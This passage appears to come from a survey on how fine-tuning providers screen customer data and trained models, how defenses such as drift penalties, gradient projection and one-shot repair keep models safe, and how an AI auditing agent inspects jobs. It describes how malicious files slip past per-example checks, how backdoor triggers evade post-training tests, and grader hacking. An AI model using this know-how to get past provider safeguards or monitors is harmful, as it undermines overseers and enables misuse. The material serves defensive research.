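In a customer question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) quotes a message that rejected a validation file (data for measuring progress during training) for violence. The message included a count of 70 and a heading for the line numbers, so the check evidently scores each line separately. Microsoft had already allowed her organization to modify the content filters on deployed models, but this permission did not apply to the file check.

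Amazon's documentation gives less detail about its screening. AWS's *Monitor your model customization job* (2026) divides a job into validation, data processing and training, and doesn't describe any of them as a safety check. But AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error message for jobs that automated tests have flagged as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's license terms, and advises customers to make sure their data follows Anthropic's usage policies. AWS doesn't explain what the tests look for. Google's instructions for creating a job in its console go from uploading the file to using the trained model and don't mention a safety check, though Google may run one that it doesn't document there.

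### How a moderation classifier scores an example

A moderation classifier is a model that labels text as belonging to forbidden categories. OpenAI offers developers a free one that accepts text and images. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation*, the documentation for a tool built on this classifier, lists 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and illicit acts. The classifier gives a probability for each category and an overall verdict. Developers can also set their own threshold, which the tool compares with the highest of the 13 probabilities.

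Classifiers of this kind typically compute a raw score $z_c$ for each category $c$ and convert it to a probability. The check then flags the example if the largest probability exceeds the threshold $t$:

$$s_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}},\qquad \text{flag if } \max_c s_c > t$$

Suppose a training example scores 0.62 for violence, 0.30 for illicit acts and less than 0.05 for everything else. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it, but the same classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through.

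Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden examples and also flags more harmless ones. In this invented file, 50 of 1,000 examples are forbidden.

| Threshold | Forbidden examples flagged (of 50) | Harmless examples flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 5 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 46 | 60 | 43% |

A provider also has to decide how many flagged examples should cause it to reject a file. At the 0.5 threshold, the classifier wrongly flags about 0.5% of harmless examples. If the provider rejected any file with a single flag, an honest customer with ten examples would fail about 5% of the time, and one with 1,000 examples would fail more than 99% of the time. So a provider has to tolerate some flags in large files. But a limit on the proportion of flagged examples can miss harmful files, because a small part of a file can do damage,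 as it did in the Clinton test on GPT-4.

A classifier that estimates the probability of violence will score a newspaper report of a murder high, but one that rates severity may score it low, because the report is factual and encourages nobody. Microsoft's limit uses severity, whereas AWS says its classifiers assign a type of harm and a level of confidence. A company training a model to sort crime reports would probably have fewer problems with a severity limit, although Ayala's classifier project failed even with one.

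If a classifier scores forbidden examples the same as harmless ones, for instance by giving both flawed and sound code a probability of about 0.001, any threshold that catches one also catches the other. This is probably why OpenAI's classifier flagged nothing in most of the malicious files that Egler and colleagues tested. OpenAI may use more than its public classifier for screening. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on its forum, a customer reports that a file was rejected even though that classifier had flagged nothing in it at a threshold of 0.001.

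### Testing the trained model

OpenAI's post-training evaluation is the best documented of the four. After a job finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. If too many examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories fell short. OpenAI has not published the thresholds, the test requests or the number of requests.

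Nine of these 13 categories are also in the public classifier's list. The other four are forbidden advice, propaganda, sensitive data and highly sensitive data, so the evaluation covers some harms that the public classifier would miss, such as the disclosure of private records. None of the categories clearly covers flawed code, a planted web address, false claims about a politician or long passages from a copyrighted novel. OpenAI acknowledges part of this gap by advising customers to run their own evaluations, but a malicious customer won't report the results.

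OpenAI suggests that customers whose models fail screening use the results to choose additional training data. This helps a company whose support assistant has unintentionally learned unsafe behavior, but it also tells a malicious customer which category the model failed. A provider could withhold the details, but honest customers would then have to guess what was wrong.

Microsoft evaluates the trained model by simulating conversations with it, as it does with base models, and checks for the same four categories as in the training file. If the rate of harmful output exceeds a limit, also unpublished, the customer can't deploy the model. The categories don't include fraud or malicious code. Microsoft runs the tests in a private workspace for each customer and logs only whether the model is deployable. This protects the customer's confidentiality, but it presumably leaves Microsoft with little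 evidence to work out later whether several rejected jobs had a common source.

Both companies also screen models that haven't finished training. When a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job, OpenAI screens the snapshot before the customer can use it, and Microsoft releases a paused job's checkpoint only after safety evaluations. Otherwise, a customer could avoid the final test by stopping early. The evaluation matters even more when a customer turns on Microsoft's automatic deployment, because the model then goes into service without anyone at the company having looked at it.

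The best evidence that Amazon tests fine-tuned models is a billing warning. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says customers may have to pay for failed fine-tuning jobs if automated tests detect model responses that break a third-party developer's terms. To get those responses, AWS or someone acting for it must send requests to the model. The document doesn't specify how many requests are sent, what subjects they cover, or whether Amazon's own models are tested.

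Microsoft does not charge for failed jobs. Charging for them makes repeated attempts more expensive for a malicious customer, but it also penalizes honest customers whose training accidentally weakens a model's refusals.

Anthropic said in 2024 that its fine-tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. It published no test results with that claim, and FAR.AI's findings of February 2025 call the claim into question. Google lets customers attach an automatic evaluation to a tuning job. This can show that a model works, but it doesn't guard against malicious customers, because the customer chooses what it measures. Google's sample code, for example, measures fluency.

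### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a provider puts 330 harmful requests to a fine-tuned model and the model refuses them all. That is the size of the set that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. If the model's true harmful-response rate is $p$ and the replies are independent, the probability of seeing no harmful answer in $n$ requests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

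$$(1-p)^{330}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/330}\approx 0.0090$$

If a model gives no harmful answers to 330 test requests, its true rate of harmful answers is probably below about 0.9%, because a model with a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of requests gives nearly the same limit. A single harmful answer among the 330 raises the limit to about 1.4%. To show a rate below 0.1%, a provider would need about 3,000 requests without a harmful answer.

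The limit of 0.9% applies to the whole set. In any one of the 11 categories, 30 refusals out of 30 show only that the rate of answered requests is probably below 9.5%. A model that answered one in twenty malware requests and refused those in every other category would still pass all 30 malware tests about a fifth of the time. Good results in the other ten categories are of little use to the provider or to a customer who cares only about malware.

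A low rate of harmful answers per request does not prevent a determined customer from getting one. Replies vary between attempts, so at a rate of 0.9%, a customer who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of at least one harmful answer. The provider might notice the repeated requests.

The calculation says nothing about requests of a different kind. Let $p_1$ be the harmful-response rate on requests like those in the test, $p_2$ the rate on some other kind of request, and $q$ the share of the customer's requests that are of the other kind. The rate in actual use is

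$$p_{\text{use}}=(1-q)\,p_1+q\,p_2$$

The provider's test limits only $p_1$, but the customer chooses $q$. In the backdoor experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, $p_1$ was 4.2% and $p_2$, the rate with the trigger, was 63.3%. A customer who includes the trigger in every request sets $q$ to 1 and gets the higher rate. Testing more ordinary requests would estimate $p_1$ more precisely but would not measure $p_2$.

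Providers also can't require a perfect score, because base models don't achieve one. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about six of the 330 requests before any harmful training, so an equally safe model would have less than a 1% chance of giving no harmful answers. Testing many categories also makes it more likely that an acceptable model will fail. If it has a 1% chance of failing each of 13 categories, and the results are independent, it fails at least one about 12% of the time. Changes to the test can also reverse a verdict without any change in the data, as may have happened to the customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, whose earlier file and settings had once passed.

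### Checks on customer-written graders

Reinforcement fine-tuning adds a grader that providers could also inspect. OpenAI documents safety screening for the training data, the test data and the trained model. For the grader, it describes technical monitoring, such as counts of replies the grader could not read and errors in its code, and it warns customers about grader hacking. These measures help customers check whether the grader works as intended, but they don't help OpenAI judge whether the grader's purpose is acceptable.

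How easily a provider can check a grader depends on its type. If a language model does the scoring, the customer's instructions to it are ordinary text, and a provider could run them through the same moderation classifier as a training file. A program is harder to check, though OpenAI at least runs the customer's Python on its own machines, without network access. On Amazon's service for its own Nova models, customers can supply a function that runs for up to 15 minutes and calls outside services, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*. Reading such a function may not reveal what it rewards, because an outside service can make part of the decision. AWS advises customers to include safety in the score but does not require it.

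A provider could instead check which replies the grader rewards. During training, OpenAI's platform already records requests, replies and scores at every validation step. The provider could run a moderation classifier over the replies and compare the average scores of flagged and unflagged ones. If 20 flagged replies average 0.9 and 180 others average 0.2, the grader is rewarding forbidden content, whatever its code looks like. A grader for the security questionnaire in OpenAI's example should show no such gap.

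This comparison would miss a harmful grader if the model never produced a flagged reply during training. A moderation classifier is unlikely to flag the calm, wrong answers that the grader in the o3-mini experiment rewarded. To catch that kind of grader, the provider would have to check the highest-scoring replies for accuracy, which requires knowledge of the subject.

### Monitoring the model in use

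OpenAI describes its monitoring mainly for GPT-5 and later models. It sorts requests by risk, and an organization that repeatedly reaches a high risk level receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access. It may currently restrict users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. The models open to fine-tuning, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, are older than GPT-5, and it is unclear how much of this process covers them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* states only that it runs safety checks on all its fine-tuned models.

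OpenAI also asks developers to attach an anonymous identifier for each of their users, so that it can block one abusive person without shutting down a whole application. This works well when a criminal uses an honest customer's chatbot, but does little against a malicious customer, who supplies the identifiers and can omit them.

Several other safeguards depend on the customer's cooperation in the same way. Google Cloud has some fixed filters and some content filters whose thresholds the customer sets. Amazon uses a separate model to check its Nova models' replies. Under AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*, approved businesses can loosen that check, except for controls such as those that protect children and privacy. Adjustable filters help a customer protect an application from its users, but against a malicious customer, a provider can rely only on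 filters the customer can't change and on granting exceptions carefully.

AWS reserves the right to run its classifiers on models fine-tuned in Bedrock, but it doesn't promise to. It describes the process as fully automated, with no human review and no storage of requests or replies. It may share statistics from the classifiers with the model's developer, and it can suspend customers who don't answer its questions. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes nearly the same arrangement for customized Nova models on SageMaker.

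The European Sovereign Cloud version of Amazon's Bedrock page no longer mentions fine-tuned models. AWS states there that it keeps all traffic to two recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days and that its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Stored text matters when the evidence is a pattern across many replies, because a provider that keeps only statistics can't go back to the replies its classifier passed.

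### What the four providers document

In the table, "unpublished" means that the provider indicates that a check or limit exists but withholds the detail.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google Cloud | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start a job | Existing fine-tuning customers only | Azure subscribers with the required role | Google Cloud customers, with no application among the steps | AWS customers, who must submit a form for Anthropic's models |
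| Check on the file | Automated screening; criteria unpublished | Four categories; severity limit unpublished | None among the steps for creating a job | Automated tests on Claude jobs; criteria unpublished |
| Test of the trained model | 13 categories; requests unpublished | Simulated conversations in four categories; their number unpublished | Optional, and designed by the customer | Implied by a billing term; details unpublished |
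| Condition for release | A pass in every category; thresholds unpublished | Harmful output below an acceptable rate; rate unpublished | Successful training | No failed automated test; thresholds unpublished |
| Monitoring of use | Risk levels for GPT-5 and later; coverage of fine-tuned models unclear | Content filters, which approved customers can modify | Fixed filters and others that the customer sets | Classifiers that AWS may run; thresholds unpublished |

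Providers have good reasons not to publish their thresholds and test requests, since a malicious customer could train against them. This secrecy prevents outsiders from calculating the detection rate or false positive rate of any of these systems. A buyer who wants to know which service is hardest to abuse can compare the categories each provider lists, but not how well the checks work.

### Why checking examples one at a time is not enough

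In published tests, fine-tuned models have given harmful answers even though their training files passed a provider's screening and the models passed its post-training evaluation. Better thresholds would catch some of these cases, but not all.

A per-example check judges each training example on its own. In its strictest form, it accepts a file $D$ with examples $z_1,\dots,z_N$ only if it accepts every one of them:

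$$S(D)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}s(z_i),\qquad s(z_i)\in\{0,1\}$$

Suppose every example in a malicious file could also appear in some honest customer's file. If the check accepts all of those honest files, then $s(z_i)=1$ for every example in the malicious file, so the check accepts that file too. The provider can reject it only by also rejecting at least one honest customer's file. A more accurate classifier doesn't change this, because the check scores each example separately and accepts any file whose examples all pass.

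The wrong car advice in OpenAI's 2025 experiments fits this description fairly well. An honest garage's training file might include any one of those answers by mistake, and a check that rejected every file containing a mistake would reject most customers. The file is suspicious because all 6,000 answers are wrong, which a reviewer can see only by considering many examples together.

Checking a small random sample of a training file would often be enough to catch harmful data. Bad health advice began to cause misalignment when a quarter of the answers were wrong. At that share, a reviewer who checks 20 random answers has only about a 0.3% chance of seeing no wrong ones. Knowing which answers are wrong is harder, and a doctor who can judge health advice may not be able to spot flawed code.

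Egler and colleagues extend the point beyond the training file, classing data filtering, post-training evaluation and moderation during use as point-wise detection. They warn that the training data may look harmless while the model behaves well except under conditions only the customer knows. Running the three checks in sequence catches more than any one of them, but it doesn't combine the evidence. A file full of oddly similar coding answers, a model that passes every standard test, and a customer who asks for nothing forbidden may each be acceptable alone. Someone who saw the file could test the model for that oddity. Automated auditors, AI agents that inspect a job before release, are an attempt to do this at a price providers can afford.

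Per-example checks are still useful because disguising harmful training data takes more skill and more attempts than uploading it openly.

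## Training methods that keep a model safe on untrusted data

A provider that can't tell whether a file is malicious can still control how the model trains on it, because the provider sets the loss function and computes every update. Researchers have used this control to mix safety examples into the customer's data, penalize drift from the base model, remove the part of each update that conflicts with safety, or repair the model after training.

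A developer that publishes a model's weights has to build in any protection beforehand, because other people then run the training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, put six such defenses into four open models and trained each defended model on harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. Continued training was the only attack used, and all 72 runs made the model more harmful. On a hosted service the provider can intervene at every step, so Hossain and colleagues describe methods that act during or after fine-tuning as suited mainly to commercial services.

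### Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

In an ordinary supervised job, the model loses nothing by forgetting how to refuse. The simplest remedy is to add examples of refusals, so that forgetting them raises the loss:

$$L(\theta)=\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{cust}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{cust}}$ is the usual loss on the customer's file, $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the same loss on the provider's safety examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. SafeTune mixes the two sets of examples, while Lisa alternates between them every few steps. BackdoorAlign adapts the backdoor technique that attackers use. The provider puts a secret signal in its safety examples and later adds the same signal to users' requests, which triggers refusals.

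Zhang and colleagues tested SafeTune, Lisa and BackdoorAlign on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a file of 100 harmful examples. Ordinary training raised the harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 95.5% in five epochs. SafeTune held it to 25.4%, Lisa to 12.0% and BackdoorAlign to 10.0%. After 20 epochs the three rates were 64.7%, 55.8% and 46.3%, so mixing had mostly delayed the increase. The range of $\alpha$ that kept both safety and task performance was wide for database code and narrow for math, which makes it hard to choose one setting for all customers.

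The choice of safety examples matters as well. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, wanted to stop narrow training data from making a model broadly misaligned, as insecure code did to GPT-4o. They scored each candidate example $d$ by how much worse a set of deliberately misaligned models predicted it than an aligned model did:

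$$s(d)=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. An example with a loss of 1.2 under the misaligned models and 0.8 under the aligned one scores about 0.5. The researchers took the highest-scoring examples, dropped the refusals because too many made the model incoherent, and added 5% to the training file. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad legal advice, the rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 25.3% to 0.8%.

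The model still gave bad legal advice almost as often as before (21.7% against 22.7%). Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to stop the spillover without blocking what the customer set out to teach. Against a malicious customer, the result is mixed. On insecure code, the defended model wrote flawed programs as often as the undefended one, and it gave fewer of the strange answers that might have led a user to report it.

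### Penalizing drift from the base model

The provider can also charge the model for moving away from where it started:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{cust}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the base model, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' predictions differ on the customer's file, and a larger $\lambda$ penalizes drift more heavily. If the job trains an adapter, the provider can get the base model's predictions by switching the adapter off, so the penalty needs little extra memory. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, after training on the legal data, the penalty cut general misalignment from 25.3% to 2.2% and the bad legal advice itself from 22.7% to 8.7%.

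Refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, so Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to concentrate the penalty there. Their loss is

$$-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Its effect is easier to see in the updates. Training pushes up the probability of each desired token as usual, but multiplies the push by

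$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the base model. At the start $r_t=1$ and $w_t=1$, which is ordinary training. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the base model, the push is at 48% strength for the first token, 2% for tokens two to five and 89% for later ones.

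With this loss, training on 100 harmful examples raised the harmful-response rate of Google's Gemma 7B to only 1.9%, compared with 81.6% in ordinary training. Llama-2-7B-Chat was nearly as resistant to harmful examples, but a training file meant to make it unconditionally obedient still raised its rate from 0% to 8.1%, and a backdoored version answered 10.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Fine-tuning for legitimate tasks mostly remained as effective. The exception was Llama on school math, where ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% but the constrained version reached only 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the improvement.

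Long training is hard on these methods too. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), existing defenses collapsed under persistent fine-tuning.

 

*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) trained five models on 300 harmful examples for 20 epochs. A fixed penalty gave only partial protection, while a penalty of adaptive strength kept harmful responses close to their starting level. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains particular tokens instead of positions, selecting the 50 whose probabilities differ most between a model with safety training and the same model without it.

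The penalty should also measure drift from the original base model. If it measured drift from the previous round's model, it would start at zero in every job, and a customer who trained in rounds could turn several small drifts into a large one.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

Mixing and drift penalties change how much the training loss rises when the model forgets its refusals, but an update can still move the model in an unsafe direction. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (January 2026) describes safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), which edits the updates directly.

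At each step, SPF computes two gradients. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The customer's gradient $g_u$ comes from a batch of the customer's examples, and the safety gradient $g_s$ comes from a single example of a refusal. If the product $g_s\cdot g_u$ is zero or positive, the customer's update doesn't raise the safety loss, and SPF leaves it alone. If the product is negative, SPF removes the conflicting component:

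$$g=g_u-(u\cdot g_u)\,u,\qquad u=\frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert}$$

Take a model with only two weights, and suppose $g_s=(3,4)$ and $g_u=(2,-4)$. Their product is $6-16=-10$, so they conflict. The safety direction is $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $u\cdot g_u=-2$, which gives

$$g=(2,-4)+2\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(3.2,\,-2.4)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the original update would lower the customer's loss by about 2.0 and raise the safety loss by about 1.0. The edited update would lower the customer's loss by about 1.6, or 80% as much, and leave the safety loss unchanged to a first approximation.

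Mixing is hard to tune because the $\alpha$ it needs depends on the user's data. With the same numbers and $\alpha=0.2$, the combined gradient is $(2.2,-2.4)$, and the safety loss still rises by 0.3. It stops rising only when $\alpha$ reaches about 0.29. For an openly harmful file with $g_u=(-3,-4)$, the exact opposite of the safety gradient, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.5. SPF needs no such setting, and on that file it would remove the whole update.

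A real model stores its weights in large matrices, so SPF applies the idea to each matrix and removes several directions at once:

$$G=G_u-U_kU_k^{\top}G_u$$

$G_u$ is the customer's gradient for one matrix, and the columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ strongest directions of the safety gradient. About ten directions are enough because the safety gradient is concentrated in a few directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ten directions account for 85% of the safety gradient's squared norm, compared with 45% for a math gradient and 35% for a code gradient. The directions from one refusal also overlapped strongly with those from a whole batch.

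Zhang and colleagues tested SPF on Llama, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained each model for five epochs on 100 harmful examples, about 7,500 school math problems, or about 77,600 database queries. The rates below are for a set of 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues built in 2023.

| Model | Customer's data | Rate before training | Rate after ordinary training | Rate after SPF | Task score, ordinary / SPF |
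|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Harmful | 1.5% | 95.5% | 1.9% | none |
| Llama | Math | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9 / 84.7 |
| Llama | Database code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 / 98.0 |
| Mistral | Harmful | 23.6% | 98.5% | 24.0% | none |
| Mistral | Math | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 51.5 / 51.5 |
| Mistral | Database code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 85.6 / 85.1 |
| Qwen | Harmful | 12.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% | none |
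| Qwen | Math | 12.1% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 80.9 / 80.9 |
| Qwen | Database code | 12.1% | 21.8% | 1.5% | 99.3 / 99.2 |

On harmful data, SPF returned each model to roughly where it began, which for Mistral means answering almost a quarter of harmful requests, so a provider can't use it to make a weak base model safe. Oddly, after training on math and code, Mistral ended up far safer than before. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SPF letting through any update that happens to agree with safety. Another possibility is that the models began to refuse too much, which tests of math accuracy and database queries wouldn't reveal.

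In a direct comparison, the researchers mixed harmful examples into the math data. Llama's harmful-response rate was 97.4% after ordinary training, 29.4% with SafeTune, 12.6% with Lisa and 0.0% with SPF. SPF added 0.35 hours of processor time to a 1.26-hour job.

The paper also proves that SPF barely slows the customer's training, assuming the removed directions are random relative to the customer's gradient. The slowdown is a factor of $r/(r-k)$, where $r$ is the number of rows in a matrix and $k$ is the number of directions removed, so removing ten directions from 4,096 slows training by about 0.2%. But the paper also finds that the removed directions and the gradient tend to oppose each other.

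### Repairing the model after training

A provider can instead train on the customer's file and repair the model before release. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) claim in *Safety at One Shot* that one example is enough for the repair. Like SPF, the paper dates from January 2026, and all seven of its authors worked on SPF, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

The repair starts from the fine-tuned weights $\theta^*$ and takes ordinary gradient steps on a single refusal $(x_s,y_s)$, going over it ten times:

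$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta;x_s,y_s),\qquad \theta\ \text{starting at}\ \theta^*$$

To find the example, the researchers searched 256 refusals for one that would move the model's answers to harmful requests back toward the base model's while keeping its answers on the customer's task close to the fine-tuned model's. The best was a general refusal to help someone get past security checks. Narrower refusals worked less well. After harmful training had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate to 95.2%, general refusals lowered it to between 0.0% and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%.

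Before training, the harmful-response rate was 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.6% for Mistral-7B and 12.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell below gives the rate after training, followed by the rate after repair.

| Customer's data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Backdoor, tested with its trigger | 92.7% → 0.0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |
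| Database code | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| Database code and 100 harmful examples | 96.7% → 0.0% | 98.2% → 17.0% | 99.4% → 10.3% |

The repair barely affected performance on the customer's task. On the mixed file, the database score fell from 97.3 to 97.1 for Llama and didn't change for the other two models. The backdoor row is the most surprising, because the repair example didn't contain the trigger. The two January papers report different values for two baselines. Llama's rate after ordinary training on database code is 18.5% here and 28.5% in the SPF paper, perhaps because the training settings differed. Qwen's is 27.0% here and 21.8% in the SPF paper's main results, although that paper reports 27.0% elsewhere.

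The researchers also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, using ten examples, the service's minimum. Training on database code had raised the model's harmful-response rate from 0.0% to 12.4%. The repair returned it to 0.0%, while the database score fell from 100.0 to 99.8. This is evidence that the method works on a large commercial model, but the training data was harmless and the damage was modest.

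Zhang and colleagues investigated why one safety example does so much and found that different refusals push the weights in nearly the same few directions, roughly opposite to the push from harmful data. They also proved that the number of repair steps doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the proof covers only how fast the loss on the safety example falls. The evidence that the model will refuse other requests comes from the experiments.

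Rao and colleagues' quick repair depended largely on the lengths of the training answers, which is a reason for caution. A provider would also have to repair every checkpoint it releases, and repair the model again whenever the customer trains it further.

### Tests against a customer who knows the defense

A malicious customer who knows how the provider trains can tailor a file to those methods. *Safety at One Shot* comes closest to testing this. In one experiment the harmful file included the repair request with a harmful answer, and in two others the researchers reworded the harmful replies. Repair still brought Llama to 0.0% and Mistral to between 16.4% and 22.8%. These attacks used some knowledge of the defense but didn't search for a file that would defeat it, and the researchers leave defenses against adaptive attackers to future work.

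The other tests are weaker on this point. The adaptive attacks in the SPF paper are prompts sent to the finished model, not training files written to get around SPF. Qi and colleagues tested their constraint against three 2023 attacks that predate it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studies a provider that freezes some of the weights, and limits its claims about mixed files to accidental contamination, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses the share of harmful data. Li and colleagues also found that a defense at one stage of fine-tuning rarely stops attacks at another, so a provider would probably need more than one method.

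Apart from GPT-4.1, the models in these experiments are small. The two January papers otherwise mainly use models with seven or eight billion weights, and Kaczér and colleagues used Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Qi and colleagues urged companies that sell fine-tuning to consider objectives like theirs, but the providers' practice is harder to assess. Anthropic did not name the technique behind its 2024 claim about the safety of fine-tuned Claude 3 models, so outsiders can't tell whether it belongs to one of these four families.

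### When a legitimate task needs the protected behavior

All four methods try to preserve some of the base model's behavior, which a customer may have a good reason to change. Kaczér and colleagues built an extreme case, an arithmetic task that swaps the meanings of the plus, minus, times and division signs. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions. With the drift penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, because the base model always assigned the right answer a very low probability. But the penalty did not lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, where the model scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

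These methods can also reduce what a model learns from reinforcement fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on school math from 66% to 91%, while training with the drift penalty raised it to 88%. Another tested method adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, to reduce the pressure on the weights to move that way. It removed about 97% of the general misalignment in supervised training, but in reinforcement training it left math accuracy at 66% or, at a stronger setting, cut it to 38%.

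For SPF, the two-weight example gives a rule of thumb. With a single safety direction, the share of the customer's progress that survives a conflicting step is

$$1-\cos^2\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of −0.1, the customer keeps 99%, which fits the tiny losses on math and database code. At −0.9 the customer keeps 19%. A security firm that wants a model to write working exploits for authorized tests might be near that end, because safety training suppresses exactly the replies in its file. The firm's gradient could look the same as a criminal's, and SPF would block both.

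The January papers barely cover such customers. The SPF paper lists a toxicity-detection task, in which the model labels abusive messages, but its main results cover only the harmful, math and code files. *Safety at One Shot* does report that too strong a correction makes a model reject innocent requests. The provider could switch the protection off for approved customers, as Microsoft does with some of its content filters, but a malicious customer who obtained approval could then fine-tune a model without it.

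## The auditing-agent experiment of 2025: inspecting a job before the model is released

A provider that exempts approved customers from protective training still has to find out what each of them trains. Few providers would pay experts to read every file and question every model. Egler and colleagues tested whether an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools and chooses its own next step) could do this work after training and before the customer gets access. Their main result is a detection rate of 56.2% at a false positive rate of 1%, and the 1% comes from a single audit.

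### What the agent can see and do

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose Anthropic model that the researchers gave instructions but no special training. They chose it over the stronger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse some of the dangerous material an auditor has to handle. A provider that wants to use its best model as an auditor may first have to loosen that model's restrictions.

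The agent can use two tools to inspect the training file. The data viewer gives the number of examples and shows one example per call. The summarizer splits the file into chunks of 100 examples, has a smaller model copy out the suspicious lines from each, and condenses the results. An audit with only the viewer and a tool for questioning the models took about 24 turns, so the agent could read at most a couple of dozen examples. If ten examples in a file of 1,000 are harmful, a random sample of 20 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. The summarizer covers the whole file, and with it the agent caught one malicious job that it otherwise missed.

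Three more tools test the models. With the question tool, the agent writes a system prompt and a request, sends them to both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and compares the replies. The standard test sends one model the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues assembled in 2023 and returns the harmful-response rate, along with every reply and its verdict. The tailored test uses the same requests but lets the agent adapt them to what it found in the file, for example by adding the file's system prompt. The last tool runs Python code, which the agent uses mainly to convert text from one form to another.

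The tailored test can catch what a fixed post-training evaluation misses, because it tries to measure how often the model would answer harmful requests from a customer who knows the training file. In one audit, a malicious model answered 84% of the harmful requests when given the file's system prompt and 10% when given an ordinary one. The base model answered none of them with the file's prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the 84%.

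Comparing the two models also accounts for harmful requests that the base model already answers. In an audit of a model trained on the ordinary Alpaca data, the fine-tuned model answered 7.33% of the harmful requests, only 2 percentage points more than the base model's 5.33%, and the agent rated the job 2 out of 10. An auditor can use the comparison to see what training changed, but not whether the customer wanted the change.

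The agent ends each audit with a risk score. Under its instructions, 0 to 2 is minimal risk, 3 to 4 low, 5 to 6 moderate, 7 to 8 high and 9 to 10 critical. The critical band is reserved for severe failures and broad misalignment across several domains, so narrow harms are less likely to score that high. In one audit of the insecure-code model, the agent described the security flaws accurately, found that the danger was mostly in programming, and gave an 8. The headline result counts a job as detected only at 9 or above, so this audit would count as a miss.

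A model that only spreads falsehoods about one politician would probably score in the middle of the scale too. The researchers assumed a customer who wants harmful answers for their own use, so their results provide little evidence about customers who deploy a harmful model to other people.

### The thirteen models

The researchers fine-tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were malicious and reproduced published attacks that passed data moderation. The researchers confirmed that each attack worked before including it.

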